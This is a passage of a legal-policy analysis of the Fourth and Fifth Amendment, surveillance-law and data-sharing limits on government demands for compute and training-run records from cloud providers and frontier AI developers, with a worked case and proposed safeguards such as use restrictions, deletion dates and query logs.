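The FBI can get a few basic facts about a customer without going to a judge by sending the provider a written demand called a national security letter. A senior official must certify in the letter that the information is relevant to an authorized investigation to protect against international terrorism or clandestine intelligence activities. The FBI can request the customer's name, address, length of service and telephone billing records. The official can also forbid the provider to tell the customer, but the provider can ask a court to review both the demand and the secrecy requirement.

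Each letter must be based on a term that specifically identifies a person, entity, telephone number or account. In the worked case, the FBI could ask who was behind a named account if it suspected the developer of working for a foreign intelligence service. It could not use a letter to ask which of the 40,000 customers had used the most compute.

The letters may not reach companies that only rent out chips. The Center for Democracy & Technology told Commerce that the letters could compel information from a remote computing service, but the statute names only wire and electronic communication service providers. A large cloud company that also runs email or messaging would count as a provider for those services. A company that offers only processing could reasonably argue that the statute doesn't cover it.

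### Section 702 after its repeal

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed much broader collection. It let intelligence agencies seeking foreign intelligence target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each one. A special court approved the general procedures for up to a year at a time, and the government then directed providers to help. Those providers included remote computing services, so the agencies could in principle collect a foreign developer's files from an American cloud, though they could not target an American developer.

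The provision expired on June 12, 2026, but collection did not stop. Existing authorizations and directives last until their own expiry dates, as does the legal protection for providers that obey them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March 2026, which will let the program run until March 2027, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that providers could still resist a directive, but that people on all sides of the debate expected such challenges to fail.

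If Congress does nothing, the government will then generally need an order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. A foreign company would not meet that test merely by training a model using more than 10^26 operations.

Congress may well act before then. In November 2026, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner were pushing to renew the program before the new Congress took office (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. One pending bill would extend section 702 unchanged. Another would require a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans. It would also narrow the definition of the companies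 that must help, and that change could affect whether the program still reaches cloud providers.

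## Objections the reporting company can raise for itself

A provider that receives a demand for customer records has its own Fourth Amendment rights, even where its customers have none. Mitch Miller could not contest the subpoenas for his bank records, but his banks could have, because the records belonged to them. A developer has similar rights in its own files when an agency tells it to report a training run. These rights mostly limit how much the regulator can ask for at once, and they let the company argue its case before anyone punishes it for refusing. They seldom let a company withhold information from a regulator forever.

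### The test for a regulator's demand

The basic test comes from *Morton Salt*, a 1950 U.S. Supreme Court case. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered a group of salt producers to stop colluding on prices, then demanded reports showing how they were complying. The Court upheld the demand because it was within the commission's authority, definite enough and reasonably relevant. The commission did not have to suspect that any producer was breaking the order. The Court later applied the test in *Shultz*.

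Agencies can usually meet this test. Commerce could easily explain why it wanted the dates, size and owner of a training run, and probably why it wanted to know how the developer protected its weights. A company has a better chance of showing that a demand is too indefinite, because both of Commerce's 2024 proposals let officials ask further questions without limiting what those questions could cover.

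The Court also expected a company to ask the agency for more reasonable terms before asking a judge to call a demand excessive. If Commerce wanted all 4.2 billion chip readings from the run in the worked case, the provider should offer weekly totals before going to court. The Court also refused to let agencies demand a "report" that nobody would reasonably call one. A developer could raise that objection if officials told it to attach its source code or weights.

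### Hotel registers in Los Angeles

A demand that passes the *Morton Salt* test can still be unlawful if the company cannot contest it without risking punishment. Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle, arrival and departure times, room, rate and method of payment. Hotels had to keep the register for 90 days and show it to any police officer who asked. An operator who refused could get six months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

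Several motel operators sued in 2003. The Ninth Circuit held that inspecting a register without consent was a search, because the register was the hotel's private property and the hotel had a right to keep others from reading it.

The Supreme Court affirmed that decision by five votes to four. Justice Sotomayor (2015), in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, held that the city had to give hotels precompliance review, meaning a chance to have a neutral decision-maker rule on a demand before they could be penalized for refusing it. Without that review, an officer could arrest an owner on the spot for refusing a search, even if police had searched the hotel ten times a day for three months and found nothing wrong.

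The city could fix this without requiring warrants or suspicion. Sotomayor suggested an administrative subpoena, often a simple form that the officer can fill in without probable cause. A hotel that objected could ask an administrative law judge to cancel it, and the officer could guard the register in the meantime if he reasonably suspected tampering. She expected few hotels to object. The procedure was not unusual, since federal agencies already had about 335 separate subpoena powers in 2002.

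The ruling also made facial challenges easier to bring. Los Angeles argued that its ordinance could not be invalid in every case, since police sometimes have a warrant, the owner's consent or an emergency. Sotomayor disregarded those cases because police could search without relying on the ordinance. She acknowledged that a facial challenge would probably fail if it was unclear what a statute allowed. A provider could therefore challenge a rule as soon as it took effect if the rule clearly allowed inspections on demand. But it would probably have to wait for Commerce to ask a follow-up question before challenging the department's vaguer power to do so.

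### Precompliance review in a compute rule

The motel operators did not challenge the duty to keep registers, and Sotomayor wrote that nothing in her opinion called that duty into question. A hotel register is quite like the customer file in the January 2024 proposal, and both record the dates and times of each visit. *Patel* therefore helps a drafter who prefers standing customer records, because a provider would have little ground under it for refusing to keep such files if officials had to use a subpoena or similar process to see them.

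Follow-up requests are riskier for the government. The January 2024 proposal gave providers 15 days to answer, and the September proposal gave developers seven days to clarify what they had already reported. A company that thought a question improper would need a way to object without incurring fines while it waited for an answer. A drafter could let the company take its objection to an administrative law judge, with penalties suspended until the judge ruled.

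It is less clear whether *Patel* gives a company any further protection against a fixed threshold report. The district court in *Shultz* had objected that banks could not challenge a demand for cash reports beforehand, and the Supreme Court upheld the reports anyway. A company also knows months ahead what a fixed report must contain and can sue before the first one is due, whereas a hotel gets no such warning when an officer arrives at the front desk. Even so, an agency could provide a review procedure so easily that omitting one would be an odd risk.

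### Industries with weaker protection

The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant or precompliance review in closely regulated industries, where a long history of government oversight leaves owners with little reason to expect privacy. Los Angeles argued that hotels were one of them. Sotomayor replied that the Court had recognized only four in 45 years:

- liquor sales
- firearms dealing
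- mining
- automobile junkyards

She wrote that hotels, unlike these businesses, posed no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare." Hotels needed licenses and had to meet sanitary standards, but so did many other businesses. Citing a brief that Google had filed in the case, she warned that if general rules like these were enough, it would be hard to think of a business that did not qualify. The law professor Rory Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, wrote that the Court had apparently narrowed the exception.

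Warrantless inspections in a closely regulated industry must still meet three conditions from *New York v. Burger* (1987). The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, the inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the rules must be certain and regular enough to take the place of a warrant. The Los Angeles ordinance would have failed the last two even if hotels had counted as closely regulated, partly because officers could choose which hotels to search and how often.

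### Trackers on fishing boats

Two appeals courts have since considered the exception in cases about GPS tracking. The Commerce Department had required charter-boat owners in the Gulf of Mexico to install devices that reported each boat's position at least once an hour, even when the owner was using the boat for pleasure. Each device cost $3,000, plus $40 to $75 a month in fees. The owners typically made about $26,000 a year, so the first year's costs would have been 13 to 15 percent of their income.

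In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce*, the Fifth Circuit set the rule aside on February 23, 2023, holding that fisheries law did not authorize the tracking and that Commerce had broken the rules for making regulations. Judge Elrod (2023) wrote early in her opinion that the rule "very likely violated the Fourth Amendment," but later said that the court was not deciding that question. The case is therefore weaker authority on the Constitution than her early remark suggests.

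Elrod concluded that charter fishing was not closely regulated, although one of the three judges did not join that part. She considered the industry's history of warrantless searches, how extensively it was regulated, whether it would threaten the public if left unregulated, and whether states had similar schemes. She also defined the industry narrowly. Commercial fishing might be closely regulated, but charter boats accounted for only about 0.2 percent of the fishing in the Gulf, and the government had no evidence that anyone had routinely searched them.

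By contrast, the First Circuit sided with regulators in 2025 over the tracking of Maine's lobster boats. According to Courthouse News, the trackers report a boat's position every minute at sea and every six hours in dock, and the owner cannot turn them off. *Court sides with government regulators over tracking commercial lobster boats* (Noyes, 2025) reports that the judges still called the tracking "minimally intrusive." The judges also found that officials had no discretion over which boats to track, and that the rule was clear enough about when the tracking happened and what it covered.

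The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. Maine's lobstermen had conceded in the district court that their industry was closely regulated, so the First Circuit had only to apply the *Burger* conditions. The case therefore offers little guidance on whether a new industry would qualify as closely regulated, but it does show how much monitoring a court may accept once an industry qualifies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian group, warns that any agency could now impose constant tracking on any closely regulated business. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Garrison, Gilliam and colleagues, March 2026), which asks the Supreme Court to review the case, describes the trackers as a trespass on the boats. If a regulator required monitoring software on a developer's machines, the developer could make the same complaint.

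The Fifth Circuit's administrative-law rulings may be more useful to an AI company than its remarks on privacy. Boat owners already had to report their trips, and the government's lawyer could not name one inaccurate report, so Elrod saw almost no benefit in collecting the same information again by satellite. If a rule made both the developer and the provider report the same run, either could ask why the government needed both reports. Commerce would have a better justification than it had for tracking the boats, because a provider's bill is a useful check on the developer's count of operations, whereas a boat's position doesn't show what anyone caught.

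All three judges agreed that Commerce should have answered public comments raising the Fourth Amendment, which it had treated as comments about keeping business data confidential. They also struck down a duty to report fees, fuel, passengers and crew, because the proposed rule had mentioned only "socio-economic data." Commerce would face the first problem if it finalized the January 2024 proposal without answering the detailed comments about the SCA, and the second if it added fields that companies could not have expected.

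### Could cloud computing or frontier AI join the list?

The government's best argument for cloud computing is that it resembles the junkyard business. The Supreme Court let police inspect junkyards because thieves sell stolen cars and parts there, and the Commerce Department justified its January 2024 proposal partly by the risk that foreign hackers would rent American machines. But criminals also rent hotel rooms, and Los Angeles defended its hotel register rule as a way to keep them out. A cloud provider with 40,000 customers, nearly all of them doing ordinary business, is much more like a hotel than a junkyard, so courts would probably reject the argument.

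Frontier AI is a closer question. Dangerous models could threaten the public at least as much as a badly run mine, as several leading developers have themselves warned. Elrod's narrow way of defining an industry might help the government, because the few companies training models with more than 10^26 operations could count as an industry even if software as a whole did not. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws specifically for large frontier developers.

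The main obstacle to treating developers as a closely regulated industry is the lack of a long history of regulation. These laws are new and mostly require publication and incident reports, so developers have had little reason to expect inspections. The Supreme Court has not added an industry to the closely regulated category since 1987. An agency also can't easily write a strict compute rule and then cite that rule as proof of close regulation. Justice Sotomayor thought Los Angeles was wise not to make that argument about its own ordinance.

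If Congress licensed frontier developers and set up regular inspections, the government's position would improve over time. For now, an agency that relied on the exception would take a considerable risk to avoid a subpoena procedure that would burden it very little.

### Monthly reports on every Airbnb host

*Patel* concerned one police officer looking at one hotel's register. In 2018 New York City required home-rental platforms to send it records of every short-term rental each month so it could look for illegal listings. For each rental, a platform had to give the address, the host's name and contact details, the number of nights, fees and some account information. The penalty for leaving out a listing was at least $1,500. According to Fortune's *Airbnb Wins Preliminary Ruling Blocking NYC Demand for Data* (2019), the law could have halved Airbnb's bookings in the city.

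Airbnb and a rival, HomeAway, sued. On January 3, 2019, Judge Paul Engelmayer blocked the law until trial because it probably violated the platforms' own Fourth Amendment rights. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019), he found that platforms had two reasons to keep user records private. Competitors could exploit the records, and users preferred a company that protected their information. Both reasons also apply to a cloud provider, since a rival could use its customer list to solicit its customers.

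The city argued that hosts had given up any privacy by accepting Airbnb's terms. Engelmayer answered that those terms might waive the hosts' rights but not Airbnb's, and that Airbnb had not waived its own rights by obeying earlier subpoenas. A provider that routinely cooperates with police could therefore still object to a broader demand.

Judge Engelmayer counted two things in the law's favor: it stated precisely what it required, and no official would enter a platform's offices. But *Fourth Amendment Limits NYC's Demands for Airbnb Customer Records*, by the internet-law scholar Eric Goldman, quotes him calling the scale "breathtaking." In 2016 the law would have covered more than 700,000 bookings on Airbnb alone, whether or not anyone suspected the host. The city had already served 15 subpoenas on the two platforms, so Engelmayer was not persuaded that it needed everybody's records. He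 asked what would stop a city from demanding every patient's medical records to look for fraud.

The missing review procedure was a separate defect. EPIC's *Federal Court* (2019) notes that the judge followed *Patel*. He held that even if the platforms' lawsuit counted as precompliance review, the city had not justified collecting so much.

The ruling is compatible with *Shultz*, though the two support different outcomes. Banks reported only unusually large cash transactions, while the platforms would have reported practically all their business in the city. Later decisions divide in roughly the same way. A Texas judge blocked the border cash order, which covered most of the affected shops' business, while the Eleventh Circuit upheld the Corporate Transparency Act, which required each company to report only on its own owners.

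Engelmayer was less receptive to the platforms' argument under the SCA. He thought users had probably consented when they accepted privacy policies allowing disclosure to government authorities. That view gives some support to a compute rule that relies on consent in the rental contract, but it was preliminary and its reasoning is open to question. Many policies allow only disclosures that the law requires or permits, and the dispute is about whether the SCA permits a report.

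Goldman called the decision savvy but "tremendously broad" and wanted to see how it fared on appeal. The city narrowed the law instead. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 64* (2020) limited the reporting duty to "qualifying" listings, in effect replacing a copy of the database with a report on listings that met a threshold. According to the City of New York, platforms would report quarterly, and only on listings that were booked for at least five nights in the quarter and offered either a whole home or space for three or more guests.

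### Four demands in the worked case

The table ranks four demands on the provider, starting with the one it would find hardest to resist under the Fourth Amendment.

| Demand | Provider's best objection | Strength | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena for the developer's identity file | The file is irrelevant to the inquiry | Very weak | A sentence explaining the inquiry |
| One threshold report on the run | The agency lacks authority, or some questions are too vague | Weak | A clear statute and a fixed list of facts |
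| Inspection of any customer file on demand | No precompliance review | Strong | A subpoena procedure |
| Monthly copy of all 40,000 files | Far more data than the agency needs, with no review | Strongest | A much narrower demand |

The subpoena ranks below the threshold report because an official chooses one account for a stated reason and the provider can ask a judge to cancel the demand. The report comes automatically, without suspicion, and may require the provider to learn things about its customer. The difference is small if the report contains only a name, dates and chip-hours. If the provider must file the report, it has a much better objection under the Stored Communications Act (SCA) than under the Fourth Amendment.

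Inspection on demand is the only one of the four that the Supreme Court has clearly rejected, at least for businesses that are not closely regulated. The authority against a monthly feed is weaker because Judge Engelmayer's ruling was preliminary and came from a trial court. But a drafter can fix inspection on demand by adding a page of procedure, while a monthly feed would remain excessive even if a judge were available to review it. Over the 145 days of the developer's run, the agency would receive five monthly copies totaling 200,000 files, five of which would concern the developer.

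The ranking would change little if officials demanded the same things from the developer. But an inspection could expose far more, because an inspector with access to the developer's machines might see its code and unreleased models as well as its customer records.

A provider may also decide that a strong objection isn't worth making. Airbnb fought a rule that threatened half its bookings in a major city, but a cloud company that depends on federal contracts and export licenses might prefer to hand over its files quietly. Its customers could not make it sue.

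### The privilege against self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give testimony that could help convict them of a crime, but companies have no such privilege. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court summarized its earlier cases as holding that neither a corporation nor its officers can use the privilege to withhold corporate records from the government. The traditional explanation is that a corporation gets its legal powers from the state, which may check how it uses them. A practical reason is that a company's own records are often the only good evidence of what it has done.

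A researcher working alone therefore loses some protection against self-incrimination by forming a company. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court made a man hand over the records of companies in which he was the sole shareholder, even though doing so might incriminate him. Prosecutors could not tell the jury that he had produced the records, but they could use what the records contained.

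An individual who trained a model without forming a company could invoke the privilege against self-incrimination, but the required-records rule limits that privilege. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court held that a fruit wholesaler could not use the privilege to withhold his sales records, because wartime price controls required him to keep them for a legitimate regulatory purpose. A rule that required developers to record their chip-hours and dates would probably fall under *Shapiro*, since training a large model is lawful and developers keep such records anyway.

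The Court limited the rule in *Marchetti v. United States* (1968). Federal law required professional gamblers to register and pay a special tax, although nearly every state had made gambling a crime and the tax authorities passed the names to prosecutors. The justices held that a gambler could refuse, because the government was not asking for records he ordinarily kept and had aimed the duty at people it already suspected of crimes.

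*Marchetti* would matter if Congress made it a crime to train above a threshold without a license and also required everyone who crossed it to report. Unlicensed individuals who crossed it would then have to report their own crime or break the reporting law. A few wealthy individuals might be in that position if the threshold were 10^24 operations, which costs about $1.4 million to reach in the worked case.

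Under an ordinary reporting rule, an individual would more likely have to file the report and claim the privilege for a particular question, such as whether the training data included stolen code. The Court took that approach to tax returns in *United States v. Sullivan* (1927), holding that a bootlegger could not refuse to file one at all.

The privilege covers only what the government compels a person to disclose, so a customer can't use it to stop a provider from handing over the provider's records. Making unlicensed training a crime would also remove one of the obstacles in the SCA. Prosecutors with specific grounds for suspecting the individual could then ask a judge for a section 2703(d) order and get the chip-hours from the provider.

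## Finding what limits remain once an agency holds the data

A prosecutor who wants the developer's chip-hours from its provider needs a judge's order under the SCA. If Commerce already has those figures in a threshold report, the prosecutor may only need to ask Commerce or search a database that Commerce shares. This is the main privacy drawback of reporting. When providers keep the records, officials need new legal process for each customer's file. They can usually keep a file they have subpoenaed, but they first needed a reason to request it. A reporting rule gives the agency every report, and officials can often search them for years without asking anyone outside the government.

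### How officials use bank reports

The Treasury's database of bank reports is probably the best evidence of what happens to compulsory reports after companies file them. FinCEN received 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Staff at 464 federal, state and local agencies can search the database with FinCEN's own tool, and they ran 2.52 million searches that year. Certain federal agencies have the data in their own systems, where they ran another 61.4 million. The combined total averages about 175,000 searches a day.

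*Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), estimates that companies filed about 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023 and that law enforcement officers opened about 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's portal during that period. In 2023 alone, officers opened less than 3 percent of the decade's reports through either the portal or their agencies' own systems.

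These percentages understate how exposed bank customers are. A search covers all the reports, including those that nobody opens, and GAO estimated that 47 percent of law enforcement agencies search cash reports as a standard step in every investigation. Officers can also read some details on the results page without opening a report, and doing so leaves no record of access. But some systems record a report as opened when an officer has only loaded a page that includes it. The study did not cover intelligence agencies.

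Criminal investigations rarely begin with a cash report. In fiscal 2025, 11.7 percent of the IRS's new criminal investigations began with a bank report, and cash reports accounted for 9.2 percent of those, or about one percent of all its investigations. The Cato Institute (2026) doubts that cash reports are effective, but it appears to have misread the 9.2 percent as a share of all investigations, which makes the reports look more useful than they are. They seem to help more with people already under suspicion, since the main subject had a cash report on file in about two-thirds of the investigations. Those people may never learn that the reports were used, because officials at four agencies told GAO that they do not mention cash reports in court records or warrants.

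A compute database would be tiny by comparison. Commerce expected at most 15 companies to exceed its thresholds, so officials could read every report. Most bank customers have some protection because nobody has a reason to look them up, but the developer in the worked case would lack that protection. But Commerce could restrict access to a few specialists, which would be much harder with millions of bank reports and hundreds of agencies.

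### When other agencies have copies

In 2019, about 14,000 people outside FinCEN could search the database directly. Another 35,000 could search full copies at 11 agencies, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026). FinCEN had no record of why it began sharing full copies. Its policy required it to reconsider each agency's need for a full copy at least every five years, but the auditors found no evidence that it had done so. One bank regulator had a full copy for more than ten years without a written agreement, until FinCEN cut off its access in 2022.

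FinCEN accepted the auditors' recommendations and said it had updated more than 70 percent of its agreements. The audit suggests that an agency can lose track of its own sharing arrangements. In 2019 FinCEN's lists showed 13 or 14 agencies with full copies, not 11. The audit concerned FinCEN's controls on access, so it is not evidence that anyone misused the data.

Copies also make it harder to know who has looked at a report. Federal agencies ran about 96 percent of the searches in fiscal 2025 through their integrated access. Those agencies must keep access logs, but GAO found that FinCEN did not track how they used the data they had downloaded.

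Congress set stricter limits for the Corporate Transparency Act's database of company owners. Federal agencies can use it only for national security, intelligence or law enforcement, and state and local police need a court's authorization. GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) reports that Treasury has given six law enforcement agencies access through a pilot program and is still developing policies to prevent unauthorized use. Three of the six have since left the pilot. These limits have had little testing, because Treasury exempted about 99 percent of the companies that once had to report.

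### A state database of prescriptions

The Constitution does not clearly prevent agencies from searching or sharing reports they obtained lawfully. In *Jabara v. Webster* (1982), the Sixth Circuit let the National Security Agency give the FBI summaries of an American lawyer's overseas messages without a warrant. It reasoned that people cannot reasonably expect one agency to withhold lawfully obtained information from another.

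The leading Supreme Court decision on government databases is *Whalen v. Roe* (1977). New York required doctors to send the state a copy of every prescription for the most dangerous legal drugs, showing the patient's name, address and age. The state received about 100,000 forms a month and entered them in a computer. Patients and doctors sued, arguing that people would avoid medicines they needed for fear of being labeled addicts.

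The justices unanimously upheld the law. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the state protected the data by keeping the forms in a secure room, running the computer offline, destroying the forms after five years and making it a crime to reveal patients' identities. Only 17 employees and 24 investigators had access. In the first 20 months, officials had used the data in just two investigations of patients.

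Stevens acknowledged that large government databases could threaten privacy, and he did not decide what would happen if a state lacked comparable safeguards. A developer could therefore argue that a compute database that hundreds of agencies could search indefinitely differs from the one Stevens considered. But Stevens was considering personal medical facts under the Fourteenth Amendment's due process guarantee, and a company would have trouble claiming the same interest in its chip-hours. The right is uncertain even for individuals, because in *NASA v. Nelson* (2011) the Court assumed without deciding that a constitutional right to informational privacy exists.

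*Whalen* is probably more useful to someone drafting a reporting requirement than to someone challenging one. Judge Brasher also relied partly on access rules and audits when he upheld the Corporate Transparency Act, so similar safeguards would help Commerce defend a compute reporting requirement in court.

### Whether a later search needs its own warrant

Another argument is that each search of a government database is a new Fourth Amendment event. It comes from the prosecution of Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident whom federal agents arrested in 2011 as he tried to fly to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. According to the Second Circuit's 2019 opinion in *United States v. Agron Hasbajrami*, he was serving a 15-year sentence when the government disclosed that some of its evidence came from warrantless surveillance under section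 702. A judge let him withdraw his plea, and he later pleaded guilty again but kept his right to appeal.

The Second Circuit held that agencies could lawfully collect an American's emails with a foreign target without a warrant. But it thought that searching the stored emails for a particular American was "a separate Fourth Amendment event" and had to be reasonable on its own. The judges compared the emails to a phone that police have lawfully seized but still need a warrant to search. They also worried that agents could search a vast collection for anyone, with no reason to suspect that person.

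The judges considered an agency looking through its own files close to ordinary police work, but they distinguished this from the FBI searching much larger databases that intelligence agencies had built for other purposes. They sent the case back because they knew too little about the searches to decide whether a warrant was needed.

In January 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York answered that question in his favor in *U.S. v. Hasbajrami* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) calls it the first ruling that officials need a warrant for such searches unless an exception applies. The government relied on an exception for foreign intelligence, but it had conducted the searches over many months and could not explain how getting a warrant would have hindered it. The judge still refused to exclude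 the evidence, because the agents had followed court-approved procedures and could not have known in 2011 that they needed a warrant.

The ruling is not settled law. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves the program's procedures, held in 2024 that these searches did not require a warrant. Intelligence officials say they often search for an American's name as a first step in assessing a threat, before they could show probable cause. The Second Circuit heard the government's appeal on April 28, 2026, according to the ACLU (2026), which filed a brief supporting Hasbajrami. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

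Congress may settle the question first if it adds a warrant requirement when it renews section 702. Sledge reports that Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime supporter of that change, said in November that he had never felt so close to real reform.

Even if Hasbajrami wins, the developer in the worked case would probably gain little. The agents in Hasbajrami's case were looking for private emails that nobody had meant to send to the government. A threshold report contains facts addressed to an agency, whose staff would normally read them on arrival. Commerce would be reviewing its own files if it looked at the report again.

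The developer would have a better argument if another agency searched a large combined database, particularly if a report included protected material such as code. The Second Circuit's distinction gives drafters a reason to keep compute reports at Commerce rather than merge them with intelligence or police records.

### Statutes that limit sharing

Commerce's proposal for developers relied on the confidentiality clause in the Defense Production Act. Under that clause, officials may not publish or disclose information that the president considers confidential or that the company asks to keep confidential, unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense. A willful violation is a crime. But the clause does not restrict how Commerce uses a report internally, and it is unclear whether giving the report to another federal agency counts as disclosing it. The International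 Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for the January 2024 proposal, appears to have no similar clause.

The Paperwork Reduction Act generally allows agencies to share information they collect if no other law forbids it. Employees of the receiving agency then face the same penalties for unlawful disclosure as employees of the collecting agency. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to sharing unclassified records, as far as the law allowed. A specific statutory ban on sharing would therefore keep compute reports within the collecting agency more reliably than an internal policy.

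The Privacy Act of 1974 is stricter, but it protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, not companies. Under the act, an agency needs a person's written consent to disclose a record about them unless an exception applies. The act could help a beneficial owner named in a compute report, but only if Commerce retrieved its reports by the names of individuals. If Commerce filed the report under the developer's name, these limits on disclosure would probably not apply.

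Its exceptions are also broad. An agency can share a record for a "routine use," meaning a purpose compatible with the one it collected the record for, if it has told the public about that use. FinCEN told auditors that two general descriptions in its public notice covered its sharing of full copies of the data. The Treasury Office of Inspector General concluded that the descriptions were not detailed enough, partly because not all of the data would be relevant to the receiving agencies' work.

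| Law | Does it protect a company's information? | Limit on sharing inside government |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Yes, if the company requests confidentiality or the president considers the information confidential | Unclear |
| Privacy Act | No | Consent or an exception, such as a routine use |
| Corporate Transparency Act | Yes | Listed agencies and purposes; a court's authorization for state and local police |
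| Federal tax code | Yes | Usually a judge's order for criminal investigations unrelated to tax |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Broad permission to share incident reports |

California's SB 53 sets no strong limit on what critical safety incident reports may be used for. State officials may send the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. They must first consider risks to trade secrets and security, but the law does not require recipients to use the reports only for safety work.

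The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 treats the two designs differently. A federal agency that has obtained a customer's bank records by request can generally transfer them to another agency only after certifying in writing that they are relevant to a legitimate law enforcement inquiry by the receiving agency. It must usually notify the customer as well. Reports that banks must file by law are exempt from these rules.

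### Three limits on the developer's report

Suppose the developer in the worked case sends Commerce a single report listing its name, owners and provider, the dates of the run and the number of operations. Without further limits, a tax examiner or a prosecutor might look up that report years later for reasons unrelated to AI. A use restriction, a deletion date and a query log would each reduce that risk.

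The tax code offers a good model for a use restriction. Federal prosecutors who want to see a tax return in a criminal investigation unrelated to tax must generally convince a judge that there is reasonable cause to believe someone committed a specific crime, that the return may be relevant, and that they cannot reasonably get the information elsewhere. Under a similar rule for compute reports, a prosecutor investigating whether a developer stole code would need a judge's permission to see the developer's report. The report would then have roughly the same protection as the provider's billing totals. The permitted purposes would have to be narrow, because a rule that allowed any use related to "national security" would exclude very little.

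A deletion date would stop the agency from accumulating a long history of the developer's research. If a developer finished two runs a year and Commerce deleted each report two years after the run ended, it would hold about four reports on that developer. Without deletion, it would hold 20 after ten years. With a threshold of 10^24 operations and 252 runs a year, it would hold about 504 reports with deletion, compared with 2,520 after ten years without it.

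The bank data suggest that investigators would lose a little from deletion. Officers opened 5.7 percent of cash reports within three years of filing, and 7.6 percent of the oldest group within nine years. FinCEN nevertheless kept cash reports accessible with no time limit until June 2024. Commerce would also need authority to destroy compute reports, either from Congress or under a schedule approved by the National Archives. The deletion date would have to apply to other agencies' copies as well.

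A query log would record who searched for the developer, when and why. It should include searches in which the officer read only a summary, which FinCEN's access data can miss. With a single report and no outside copies, Commerce could quite easily keep a complete log and tell the developer each year how many times officials had looked, with a delay for active investigations. The log would help the developer prove an improper search, though it would not stop one. Hasbajrami learned about the warrantless surveillance in his case only after he went to prison.

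Commerce could put all three limits in its regulation, but it could also amend them later. Limits in a statute would be harder to change, though Congress could still remove them. In 1942, Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records for the war effort. A later Congress could likewise suspend a use restriction on compute reports, but this would affect only the reports that Commerce had not yet deleted.
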